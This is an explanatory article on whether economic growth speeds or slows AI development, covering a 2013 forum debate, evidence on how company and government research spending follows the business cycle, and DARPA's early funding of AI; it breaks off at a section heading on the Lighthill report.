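# Does economic growth speed up or slow down the development of AI?

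## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's gross domestic product (GDP) after inflation. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the economy for money, machines and people, so a richer society may develop AI sooner. But this is not certain, because prosperity also changes what the ablest programmers do with their time. It can free them to work on whatever interests them, but it can also draw them into better-paid work elsewhere or let them stop working.

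Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, raised the question in this form in June 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in those risks. His post was called *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" is short for friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. He thought slower growth would probably improve the chances of friendly AI because it would leave more time for safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid causing harm.

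Yudkowsky's argument depended on the premise that economic growth puts more resources into AI. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted that a small boost to the economy would matter much. Yudkowsky answered that, other things being equal, a wealthier planet will have more AI researchers, and he gave odds of at least ten to one that growth affects AI work.

The commenter jimrandomh was less sure. He warned that he wanted growth to turn out harmless, which might bias his reasoning. He questioned whether capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more) always increases with growth. "The limiting input is top programmers," he wrote, and he argued that a stronger economy does not create them in any straightforward way. It gives them more freedom to choose what to work on, so fewer end up on trivial work like getting people to click on ads, but it also lets them retire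 more easily. These effects work in opposite directions, and he did not know which was stronger. He also thought chip research already had all the money it could use, so the price of computing would keep falling at much the same pace whatever the economy did.

Yudkowsky replied, "We could check how economic status affects science funding." That is a sensible test of his own premise but a poor one of jimrandomh's, because figures on government spending cannot show whether a programmer left an advertising firm for a research group or stopped working altogether. Neither man offered data, and the exchange moved on to generational change in American institutions.

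Other participants found further gaps. Kawoomba observed that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence can outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow both economies while speeding up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with the general point. John_Maxwell asked whether better prospects in other industries might draw investment away from software. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), a separate reply that month, Katja Grace argued that growth without much population growth mostly means each person gets more done, so the number of AI researchers at any one time need not change much.

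### Three meanings of a stronger economy

"A stronger economy" can mean a higher level of income, a faster rate of growth, or a boom as opposed to a recession. Yudkowsky used all three meanings. His "wealthier planet" has a higher level of income. He also asked readers about two worlds with different growth rates, one where real GDP grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years, and one where it grows by 1% and doubles in about 70. And he half-joked about hoping for an indefinite Great Recession, the slump that began in 2007. Recessions are part of the business cycle, the swings of output above and below its long-run trend. Economists call an activity procyclical if it moves with those swings, countercyclical if it moves against them, and acyclical if it does neither.

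Some figures from the thread show how far the three can differ. Wei Dai, another participant, supposed that AI takes 1,000 units of work and that the world does 10 units a year. With no growth the job takes 100 years. Now let research keep pace with the economy:

- If the economy is twice as rich from the start, but does not grow, the world does 20 units a year and finishes in 50 years.
- If the economy starts no richer but grows by 5% a year, it finishes in a little over 35.
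- If a boom lifts output 5% above trend for three years and then ends, the world gains 1.5 units of work and finishes about two months early.

Which world finishes first depends on how far away AI is. If only 200 units of work remain, the richer world finishes in 10 years and the growing one in about 14, because growth has had little time to compound. The same holds at more realistic growth rates. After three years, an economy growing at 4% is only about 9% larger than one growing at 1% from the same start. The growth rate therefore matters less to someone who expects advanced AI within a few years than it did to Yudkowsky in 2013, when he was comparing arrival dates of 2035 and 2055.

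The example assumes that research rises in step with output, which jimrandomh doubted. Without that assumption, the effects under the three meanings can differ in direction as well as size. Retirement depends mainly on the wealth a programmer has accumulated, so it is tied to a high level of income. A boom makes it easier to leave a dull job, but it also raises that job's pay. Faster growth that people expect to last gives them a reason to stay at work, since next year's salary will be higher than this year's. A finding about recessions therefore does not settle how a permanently richer world would affect AI development.

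Later in the thread, Yudkowsky proposed a cleaner comparison, between the actual world of 2013 and one that had reached the same level of development by 2003. This holds income fixed and varies the speed of getting there. It fits his concern about having enough time for safety research, but it leaves out any effects of wealth itself.

### What AI development runs on, and how to measure its speed

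The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists data, specialised labour and large amounts of compute as the things an AI developer needs. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Money therefore affects AI development indirectly, by paying for these inputs.

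*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides compute into three uses: training the final model, running experiments, and running AI systems that help with research. By one estimate it cites, the final training run took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. AI labour has also become an input, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

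Accumulated ideas matter too. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent λ gives the return to adding researchers. The exponent on A can be positive, if old ideas help people find new ones, or negative, if the easy discoveries are made first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the exponent on A is well below 1, which means that steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. Someone has to fund that effort, which is one reason to expect the wider economy to matter in the long run.

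In AI, the stock of ideas consists largely of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same performance from less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies this progress by improvements in hardware and growth in hardware spending, and finds that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year. Of the three factors, the economy affects spending most directly. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from growth in compute, because some methods help only at large scale. If so, spending on chips also produces some of the gains that statisticians attribute to better ideas.

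All these inputs grow far faster than GDP. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the leading AI companies have two to three times as many staff as a year earlier, and the total stock of AI chips is about 3.3 times as large. In recent years AI has expanded mostly by taking a larger share of the world's resources, and the difference between 1% and 4% economic growth matters little compared with that shift unless it helps cause the shift.

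The speed of AI development is harder to define. In 2013 the participants thought in terms of an arrival date, which is what people ultimately care about but nobody can observe in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two measures of algorithmic progress that researchers can estimate from past models: how much less compute a given capability takes each year, and how much more capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers can also track the best systems on a common scale, as the research group Epoch AI does with an index that combines many tests. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when companies began to build "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI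 Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A change of technique can therefore alter the pace of AI independently of the business cycle.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such index has a true unit. One more point on an AI test may be a small step or a large one, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. This weakens any claim that AI progress "doubled". It matters less for comparisons of spending, headcount or compute, and most evidence about the economy concerns those.

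### The routes from the economy to AI

Each route in the table runs from a stronger economy to one or more inputs. The last column gives the direction that simple reasoning suggests, before considering any evidence.

| Route | What a stronger economy changes | Main inputs | Expected effect on AI's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company research | Profits and credit grow, but so does the reward for making and selling existing products | Researchers, compute | Unclear |
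| Government science funding | Tax revenue rises | Researchers, ideas | Faster, unless governments spend more in slumps |
| AI investment | Investors have more to put into chips and data centres | Compute, data | Faster |
| Supply of talent | More people can train as researchers, but other industries bid for them | Researchers | Faster after some years, possibly slower before |
| Autonomy | Top programmers can more easily choose their own work | Researchers, ideas | Faster if they choose AI |
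| Retirement | Top programmers can afford to stop | Researchers, ideas | Slower |

"Top programmers" here means the small group of engineers and researchers whose work is thought to determine how fast AI develops. Whether such a group exists, and whether it still determines the speed, is debatable.

It is unclear whether companies do more research in booms or in slumps, because two forces push in opposite directions. The opportunity cost of research is the profit a firm gives up when it puts people on research instead of production. This cost is high in a boom, when customers are buying, and low in a slump, which gives firms a reason to do their research in bad times. But a firm may also face a credit constraint, meaning it can't borrow for a project that would pay off. Credit constraints tighten in a recession, and a firm without cash then has to cut its research spending even though the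 opportunity cost has fallen.

The retirement route depends on what economists call a wealth effect, which is the change in how much people work when they become richer but their wage stays the same. A programmer whose shares double in value has more money and the same salary, and may well work less. If the salary doubles instead, stopping work would also mean giving up twice as much pay, so the programmer might work either more or less.

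Economists would like to express each route as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. When one effect leads to another, their elasticities multiply. Cunningham and colleagues assume, in one version of their model, that additions to compute rise one for one with economic output. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another theoretical model, sets the elasticity of progress to research compute at one half, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Together, these imply that an economy 10% larger would in time have 10% more research compute and about 5% faster progress. Both numbers are the modellers' assumptions. The first is a more exact form of Yudkowsky's 2013 premise, applied to machines. Cunningham and colleagues set the number of human researchers outside the model, where it does not respond to output,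 so the model cannot account for autonomy or retirement.

New technology also raises growth, as a commenter called elharo pointed out in 2013. If AI makes the economy more productive, growth and AI progress will rise together even where growth has no effect on AI. This is a minor problem for GDP so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The problem is serious inside the AI industry, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the compute behind the next models.

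## Do companies do more research in good times or in bad?

Companies generally spend more on research in good times, although a long-standing theory predicts the reverse. Economists usually trace the theory to Joseph Schumpeter, who saw recessions as a chance for an economy to reorganise more efficiently. In the modern version, recessions encourage research because its opportunity cost is lower when companies have fewer orders. Recessions do not seem to make research harder. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, cites evidence that a given research effort yields about as many patents in a recession as in a boom.

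The argument holds only if research and production compete for the same people. If research mainly uses goods that the firm has to buy, theory predicts that it will rise and fall with the economy, as Ouyang (2009) notes in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*. Labour is the main input in most company research, so the assumption is reasonable for the industries economists have studied. It is less safe for AI, where research also needs large amounts of compute.

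Four forces, however, discourage research in a slump. A company has less cash of its own, and credit gets harder to obtain just when it needs to borrow. Customers buy fewer new products, so an invention that is ready in a slump earns less. Rivals may also copy the invention. If copying takes them a year, the inventor makes most of its profit in that year, so it wants that year to fall in good times.

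### An example with two teams

A software firm might have two teams of programmers, each costing $1 million a year in wages. A team working on the existing product brings in $4 million of sales in a boom and $1.5 million in a slump. The firm also has two research projects, each of which would take one team a year. One would lead to an invention worth $5 million in later profits, and the other to one worth $3 million.

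In a boom, the better project is worth $5 million, more than the $4 million of sales the team would otherwise bring in. The weaker project is not worth doing, so the firm puts only one team on research. In a slump, both projects are worth more than the $1.5 million of sales each team would otherwise bring in, so the firm would like both teams on research. Wages do not affect the comparison, since the firm pays them either way.

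The firm still has to find the money for wages. If both teams do research, it pays $2 million and earns nothing. Even if one team does research and the other works on the existing product, sales of $1.5 million don't cover the wages. A firm that has no savings and cannot borrow has to keep both teams on the existing product.

Savings do not sustain research in a slump if the slump makes inventions much less valuable. Suppose rivals copy every new product within a year, and a product launched in a slump earns a quarter of what it would earn in a boom. The better project is then worth only $1.25 million in a slump, so even a rich firm does not pursue it.

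| Type of firm | Teams on research in a boom | Teams on research in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Has savings, and inventions keep their value | 1 | 2 |
| Has no savings and cannot borrow | 1 | 0 |
| Has savings, but rivals copy quickly | 1 | 0 |

A firm that cannot borrow and a firm that fears being copied both cut research in a recession, so the cut alone is not enough to identify the cause. Economists therefore compare well-funded firms with poorly funded ones, and industries where products become obsolete quickly with industries where they last.

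### How closely research follows the economy

Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared US company research with GDP from 1954 to 2002. Growth in either research spending or the number of research scientists and engineers slowed in almost every recession year, with the exception of the early 1980s. Spending and headcount moved closely together, which suggests that companies changed how much research they did, not just the price they paid for it. In his fuller study, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), Barlevy estimated that research spending grows about 0.7 percentage points faster when GDP grows one point faster.

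Research rises less with output within single industries than across the whole economy. Ouyang studied 20 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998 and found that a 10% rise in an industry's output came with 1.35% more research in the same year and about 3% more over two years. The same-year figure is a fifth of Barlevy's estimate for the whole economy.

Ouyang (2011), in *Pro-cyclical Aggregate R&D*, traces the difference to the way industries rise and fall together. Ouyang split the economy into 22 industries and attributed less than 6% of the overall pattern to the link between an industry's research and its own output. The rest came from links between one industry's research and another's output. The share is small partly because only 22 of the 484 possible pairings match an industry with itself. Even so, the result suggests that an industry's research tracks the output of other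 industries almost as closely as its own. A general recession could therefore slow research even in an industry whose own sales held up.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies*, Sedgley, Burger and Tan (2018) found that company research across 22 countries rose and fell with GDP between 1982 and 2011, responding about as strongly to falls in GDP as to rises.

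These correlations reflect more than the economy's effect on research. Ouyang thinks new technology probably causes part of the pattern, by both raising output and opening up more things to investigate.

### Is a shortage of money the reason?

The best evidence that credit constraints affect whether companies do more research in good times or in bad comes from France. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, followed about 13,000 French firms over roughly a decade. They reported that research investment tended to rise in bad times at firms without credit constraints, and in good times at firms with tight ones. The median firm had around 30 employees.

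*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, a 2008 working paper by Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the results. It identified firms short of credit through a French rule that requires banks to report any firm that fails to pay a supplier. Other banks see the report and lend the firm less. About 7% of the firms missed a payment in any one year. Across all firms, a 10% fall in sales raised the share of investment going to research by about 0.2 percentage points in the same year, from an average of 5%. In firms with a recent missed payment, a 10% fall in sales lowered the share by about 0.25 percentage points, and a rise in sales did not raise it by a matching amount. Credit made a difference only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets to offer as security.

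These results support Schumpeter less than the summary suggests. Research rose as a share of investment in bad times, but the amount of research fell. A 10% fall in sales cut yearly research investment by about 0.15% of the firm's existing research stock, and cut physical investment by about 1.3% of its stock of buildings and machines. Research gained share mostly because firms bought less equipment. Aghion and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only changes in sales that came from exchange rates and foreign demand, which a firm does not control. In firms without credit constraints, the rise in research's share during bad times was then no longer statistically detectable, but the effect of credit constraints remained.

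The French figures also cover only the research costs that accountants treat as an investment. Total research spending includes more of the researchers' wages, which are steadier over the business cycle. A recession may therefore have less effect on the number of researchers than the French figures imply.

Barlevy doubts that credit is the main explanation. He looked at publicly traded American companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million, roughly the top third on each measure. If a shortage of money were holding research back, these firms should have done more of it in recessions, but their research growth dipped even more than that of other firms. Large firms also do most company research. Those with at least 5,000 employees accounted for 81% of it between 1957 and 1998, so even if credit constraints hold back small firms, they cannot easily explain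 a fall in the total.

Ouyang (2011) argues in *R&D, Liquidity Constraint, and the Schumpeterian View* that comparing listed companies with one another is a poor test, because nearly all of them are well funded. Ouyang instead studied 16 industries, including firms outside the stock market. Research tended to rise with output in 11 industries and to fall as output rose in the other five, though it was clearly countercyclical only in petroleum refining. That industry also had the highest net worth for its size, at more than twice the average, but drug and electronics companies held more cash for their size and their research was not clearly countercyclical. After allowing for changes in net worth and for the tendency of good and bad years to persist, Ouyang found a countercyclical pattern across industries. This suggests that the opportunity-cost effect exists but that stronger forces usually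 hide it.

Another of Ouyang's tests, in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, comes closer to the two-team example. Ouyang used movements in GDP to try to isolate changes in output that came from customer demand. When weak demand cut an industry's output by 10%, its research fell by about 7%. When strong demand raised output by 10%, research also fell, by about 9%. Firms seemed to cut research in good times because they moved people to production, and in bad times because they ran short of money.

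This would explain a lot if it were true, but the evidence is fragile. Without the adjustment for demand, research moved with output equally in both directions. GDP is also an imperfect measure of demand, because new technology affects it. A stricter version of the test used the output of each industry's main customers and again found that research fell whether demand rose or fell. But it covered only ten industries, six of them tied to construction, and one estimate implied that research fell by 23% after a 10% rise in demand. Sedgley and colleagues found no such asymmetry across countries. In their data, research still rose and fell with the economy after they accounted for credit, which mattered mainly in the recession of 2008–09.

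Credit constraints thus explain much of what happens in small firms and only part of what happens in the total.

### Does fear of copying matter?

Barlevy's own explanation combines weak demand with imitation. A patent has to describe the invention, so rivals can learn from it and build something better. A firm that expects to profit for only a few years will not want those years to fall in a recession. It could do the research during the recession and hold the product back until the recovery, but inventors tend to apply for patents soon after a discovery.

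If this is right, research should follow the business cycle most closely where products go out of date quickly and where patents give little protection. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, reported that research spending was more procyclical in industries with faster obsolescence, and that innovation was more procyclical in industries with weaker patent protection.

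Part of that result disappeared when the data were corrected. Van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues (2018) found in *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* that missing research figures had been recorded as zeros in 38% of the 71,264 observations. A firm that failed to report its research for one year therefore appeared to have stopped and then restarted it. After removing these cases, they estimated that a 10% rise in industry output went with 0.9% more research on average, down from 1.6%. Research still rose and fell with output in most firms, but the pace of obsolescence no longer made a reliable difference to how closely spending followed output.

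An industry's dependence on outside finance did seem to matter in the corrected data, but the direction of its effect was inconsistent. When van Ophem and colleagues used industry output, they found in some versions that this dependence made research more procyclical. When they used each firm's own output, it made research slightly less procyclical. They re-examined only research spending, so their work doesn't settle whether weak patents affect the timing of innovation. Fear of copying is a plausible reason for well-funded firms to cut back on research in recessions, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

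### Does the kind of research change?

Firms can shift their research towards unfamiliar fields even while total research spending falls. In *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle*, Gustavo Manso, Benjamin Balsmeier and Lee Fleming compared the technical fields of firms' new patents with those of their earlier ones. Firms moved towards unfamiliar fields in recessions and towards familiar ones in booms, especially in industries whose sales vary most with the economy. Opportunity cost could explain this. Improving a product that is selling well brings in money at once, so a firm gives up more by exploring when sales are strong.

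SUERF's *Innovation, industry equilibrium and discount rates* describes a theoretical model that produces a similar result through a different mechanism. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require to wait for a future profit. In the model, a high rate discourages new firms from entering an industry, while established firms do more research and more of it is exploratory. If investors demand higher returns in recessions, total research can fall even as some established firms do more.

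Companies also improve their businesses in many ways that formal research spending leaves out. Barlevy cites evidence that retraining, retooling and reorganisation increase in recessions. Rivals learn less from these changes than from a new invention, so companies have less reason to wait for a boom. Francois and Lloyd-Ellis argue that at least one theory in Schumpeter's tradition is therefore compatible with research spending that rises in booms and falls in recessions. They would not expect research to follow the same timing as other innovative work, because it depends heavily on existing knowledge and its uses are distant and uncertain.

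For AI, the kind of research companies do could matter as much as how much they spend. If progress depends on occasional new techniques, as with the reasoning models of 2024, a move towards exploratory research might partly make up for a smaller budget. The patent evidence cannot show this, because AI researchers publish many of their ideas as papers and companies keep others secret.

### The Great Depression

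The Great Depression is a longer and harsher test than any recession since. In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti compared hard-hit American areas with areas that suffered less. In the worst-hit areas, independent inventors took out far fewer patents for years, mainly because they lost access to finance. Young and inexperienced inventors cut back most, and the lost patents were more often of low quality.

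Large firms took out more patents over the same period, and the change was again largest among young inventors. The Depression thus sped up the shift of invention from individuals to companies. This fits the French evidence on credit, but a loss of independent inventors need not cause an equal loss of inventions, because some people who could no longer work for themselves could work for a company with its own laboratory.

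Alexander Field, an economic historian, goes further and calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. His evidence is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. By his estimate, it grew about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941 in the private economy outside farming, compared with about 2% in the 1920s. He attributes the growth partly to company laboratories, which employed about 11,000 scientists and engineers in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940, but also to new government-funded roads that made trucking more efficient.

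Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later recalculated the figures with better measures of workers' skills and concluded that the 1930s did not have the century's fastest productivity growth. Productivity also depends on when businesses put inventions to use, which may be long after the research. The growth of the laboratories is more direct evidence. It shows that companies can expand research during a decade of weak demand, but not that weak demand caused the expansion.

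### Cash-rich companies and start-ups

A recession would probably hurt AI start-ups that depend on investors more than technology companies that pay for research out of profits. Like the French firms with credit problems, many start-ups are small, rely on outside money and own little that a lender could seize. Selling shares instead of borrowing does not remove the problem. In a paper reported by R&D Today, David Audretsch and four co-authors argue that downturns raise the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. A research project then needs a higher expected return before a company will fund it.

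*Innovation During Challenging Times* (Vukotić, Zubairy and Cascaldi-Garcia, 2025) also finds an advantage for American companies with money. After valuable inventions, identified by the stock market's reaction to newly granted patents, research spending rose most in firms with plenty of cash, little debt or a strong ability to raise money from shareholders, especially in downturns. If valuable AI discoveries continued through a recession, rich companies would be better placed to follow them up. They could also hire researchers from start-ups that had run out of funds, so total research would fall by less than the number of failed start-ups suggests.

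Rich companies would not necessarily do more research in a downturn than in a boom, since Barlevy's well-funded firms cut back too. An AI company does have one reason to do more research in a downturn, as Schumpeter expected. It can use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments, so if customers bought less, research would cost it less in lost sales. That applies only to chips it already has. New ones still take cash, and a large company that spends more than it earns depends on investors just as a start-up does.

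The business cycle ordinarily has a small effect compared with the growth of AI companies. At Barlevy's rate of about 0.7, a recession that left GDP 5% below trend would lower company research spending by about 3.5%, while leading AI companies have recently been doubling or tripling their staff each year. A recession could slow them much more if it caused investors to withdraw, but we can't judge how likely that is from estimates for oil refiners, drug makers and small French firms.

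## Does government science funding rise and fall with the economy?

Government research spending rises and falls with the economy on average, but by less than company research spending does. Large changes usually have political or military causes, especially in public funding for early AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed checking how economic status affects science funding. Evidence from the business cycle only weakly supports his premise, but the link is stronger in the long run because a richer country has more to spend.

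In theory, government science funding could either rise or fall in a recession. Tax revenue falls and unemployment benefits cost more, and research is easy to cut because voters don't feel the loss for years. But a government may also spend more on research, to support the economy or to replace work that companies have dropped. Part of the budget hardly changes, since many grants run for several years and public laboratories cannot easily dismiss staff.

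### Evidence from 29 countries

In *Public R&D investment in economic crises*, Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2024) tested which tendency is stronger, using data from 1995 to 2019 for 29 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They measured public research spending in two ways. The first is the amount governments planned to spend on research, taken from their budgets. The second is the amount of government money that companies, universities and laboratories actually spent on research, taken from surveys of those organisations.

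In simplified form, their main model is

research this year = a × research last year + b × GDP growth + other influences

The research figures are in logarithms, so b is roughly the percentage change in spending that goes with one extra percentage point of GDP growth. A positive b means public research spending is procyclical. The other influences are the size of the economy, the previous year's budget balance, public debt, interest rates and a fixed term for each country, which removes permanent differences between countries.

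Pellens and colleagues found that when GDP growth was one percentage point higher, government spending on research was 0.45% higher and the amount budgeted for research was 0.34% higher. They infer that governments' research spending follows the economy more closely than governments plan. However, the difference between the two estimates is small compared with their margins of error, so it may be due to chance.

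Barlevy found that research at American companies grew about 0.7 percentage points faster for each extra point of GDP growth. The comparable figure for governments is 0.43, though it comes from different countries and decades. If GDP growth dropped from 3% to minus 2%, public research funding would, on average, be about 2% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Some of the fall in research funding comes later. When the budget balance was worse by 1% of GDP, government-financed research was about 0.4% lower the following year. A recession that widened the deficit by 3% of GDP would therefore reduce this research by about another 1%. Because each year's spending also depends on the previous year's, the effect of a cut fades slowly.

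Most of the adjustment in government science funding happens at universities and government laboratories. When economic growth was one percentage point higher, university research received 0.5% more public money and government laboratories received 0.6% more. Pellens and colleagues found no clear link between the economy and government funding for research done by companies, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large link.

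### What governments do in recessions

Government research spending follows GDP mainly while the economy is growing. In years when GDP fell, governments on average kept research spending roughly steady. The countries with the strongest records of innovation raised it, and their government-financed research grew about half a percentage point faster for each percentage point that GDP fell.

This last result deserves some caution, because the findings for the other countries changed between two versions of the study. In the 2021 version, *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises*, Pellens, Peters and colleagues used data from 28 countries up to 2017. They ranked European countries on a European scoreboard and grouped six innovative non-EU countries separately. In the 2024 version, they ranked every country on the Global Innovation Index.

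| Countries | Public research in recessions, 2021 version | Public research in recessions, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation leaders | Rises in Europe, no clear pattern elsewhere | Rises |
| Innovation followers | Rises | Steady |
| Moderate innovators | Falls | Steady |

The index is also a problem because it dates from 2020, after the period studied, and includes research among its components. A country may therefore have reached the top ten partly because it protected its research budget through the slump of 2008–09.

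The 2021 version is more informative about the United States, the most important country for AI. It grouped the United States with Switzerland, Israel, Japan, Canada and Australia, and its estimate for this group in recessions was too imprecise to show whether funding rose or fell. Pellens and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kim, covering 1981 to 2008, which found that public research was countercyclical in countries such as Germany and Japan, where governments and companies coordinate closely, and acyclical in the United States and Britain.

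In the 2021 version, Pellens and colleagues found that public research spending followed the economy two to three times as closely in highly indebted countries as in others, but only while economies were growing. In recessions, it held steady in both groups. Only four countries counted as highly indebted, so their particular politics could explain much of the difference.

A recession's effect on government science funding can be delayed, as it was after 2008. Most OECD governments did not cut their research budgets in 2009, the worst year of the slump, and Germany expanded its programmes considerably. After 2010, when public debt became the pressing problem, several European countries that had at first maintained their research budgets could no longer do so, and Spain and Greece made severe cuts. Comparing research funding with GDP in the same year would miss much of this effect.

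None of these correlations can show why a government changed its budget. A party that favours science may win an election in the same year that growth picks up. Research funding may also affect growth, since public research counts towards GDP and later raises output through new inventions. The figures also cover all of science, so AI funding could rise in a year when the total fell.

### Why American research budgets change

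Another way to find out what drives funding is to read what politicians said when they changed it. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) did this for the five agencies that fund about 90% of American federal research, using budgets from 1947 to 2019. They identified every year in which an agency's research funding, adjusted for inflation, rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5%, then read presidential speeches, congressional committee reports and newspapers to establish the motive for each change.

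Of 257 large changes, they attributed only 46 to short-run economic conditions. Most of the rest served a particular mission, such as landing on the Moon, building missile submarines or reducing deaths from cancer. They found no case in which Congress raised research spending because a boom had brought in more revenue. The February 2026 update of a companion paper, *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, counts 218 large changes rather than 257, so the total depends somewhat on definitions.

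The 46 changes also went in both directions. Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, Congress cut funding for civilian research to reduce the deficit and inflation. The oil shocks of the 1970s hurt the economy but led to more energy research. The 2009 stimulus act, which Congress passed to fight the recession, raised funding for medical research at the National Institutes of Health. That funding fell again in 2010 when the extra money ran out. The stimulus is the clearest example of a slump increasing American science spending, but the increase was brief. Although a grant of a year or two can keep a laboratory open, it is too short to support a student through a whole doctorate.

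The count probably understates the economy's influence. It leaves out small changes, such as a budget that grows by 2% a year in good times. Fieldhouse and Mertens also class cuts aimed at long-term deficits, including the 2011 spending caps, as unrelated to short-run conditions, although the recession had helped to create those deficits. Politicians' stated reasons are also limited evidence. A government with plenty of revenue can more easily afford a Moon landing, but its leaders will justify the landing without mentioning the revenue.

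At the average rate that Pellens and colleagues estimated, a five-percentage-point drop in growth would reduce public research funding by about 2%. That is too small to count as a large change in the American record, which includes hundreds of larger changes that Congress made for other reasons.

Short swings in funding matter less for technology than for the people who depend on the grants. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that after an unexpected increase in research budgets, the government's accumulated stock of research took 8 to 10 years to peak. For civilian research, an increase large enough to raise that stock by 1% was associated with about 0.2% higher business productivity after 15 years. A cut that Congress reverses within a year or two would have little effect on this timescale. For defence research, they found little sign of lasting productivity gains within 15 years. That window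 may understate the return on early AI research in America, most of which defence agencies paid for, because some of its results took longer to reach the market.

### Public research as a share of GDP

A permanently richer country probably pays for more public research, roughly in proportion to its income. Across the countries and years that Pellens and colleagues studied, GDP grew by about 2.7% a year and government-financed research by about 3.0%. In the simpler versions of their model, a country whose economy was 10% larger had between 6% and 13% more public research, depending on the method.

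Governments sometimes set targets for research spending as a share of GDP. The European Union's target was 3% by 2020, and China's was 2.5%. These targets include research by companies, but a government that takes one seriously has to find more money whenever the economy grows.

Public research spending averages 0.74% of GDP among the innovation leaders, 0.60% among the followers and 0.40% among the moderate innovators. A country that raised its share from 0.40% to 0.74% would nearly double its public research spending. If the share stayed fixed, the same increase would take more than two decades of 3% economic growth.

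When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the US federal government paid for nearly two-thirds of the country's research, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). From the late 1960s, federal research spending fell as a share of GDP even as the country grew richer. Fieldhouse and Mertens trace much of this decline to cuts in defence and space research once the Moon landing was over and the main nuclear weapons were in place.

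Companies meanwhile became the larger funders of research. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* puts research spending by the big technology companies above $200 billion a year, more than the federal research budget. But over the postwar period, the American government spent about 0.23% of GDP on basic research, which seeks knowledge without a product in mind, while private funders spent about 0.14%. Private funders spent more on turning knowledge into products.

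### Public money in AI's first decades

AI depended on governments far more in its early years than it does now. A private foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, but the growth that followed needed public money, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). From 1962, most of that money came from a US Defense Department research agency now called DARPA. The agency concentrated its support on a few universities, chiefly the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon.

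The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that this made the field vulnerable because AI research took place in a handful of laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had produced little that anyone could sell. A few officials could therefore change its prospects, whatever the economy was doing.

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over universities, so Congress restricted the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. The National Research Council dates the decisive law to 1969 and Haigh dates it to 1973, but both attribute it to this worry, which had nothing to do with the economy.

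Accounts differ on how much funding AI research lost. An article in Technology's Stories says DARPA cut AI funding at the start of the 1970s because researchers had not delivered what they promised. The National Research Council found that funding for the three main universities did not fall much, but that DARPA asked for more reports and more practical results. If so, researchers kept most of their funding but lost the freedom they had in the 1960s to do open-ended research.

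A speech recognition programme shows the damage such a decision could do. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to building a computer that could understand continuous speech, and it planned a second five-year phase. A Carnegie Mellon system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency dropped the second phase.

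The research survived elsewhere. IBM kept funding work on speech, and two Carnegie Mellon students from the programme, James and Janet Baker, joined its laboratory in 1975 before founding Dragon Systems. DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984. Dragon's successful dictation software went on sale in 1997, more than 20 years after the work it grew out of. An idea survives a cut in public funding if a company can hire the people who understand it, though in the 1970s few companies wanted to.

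### The Lighthill report

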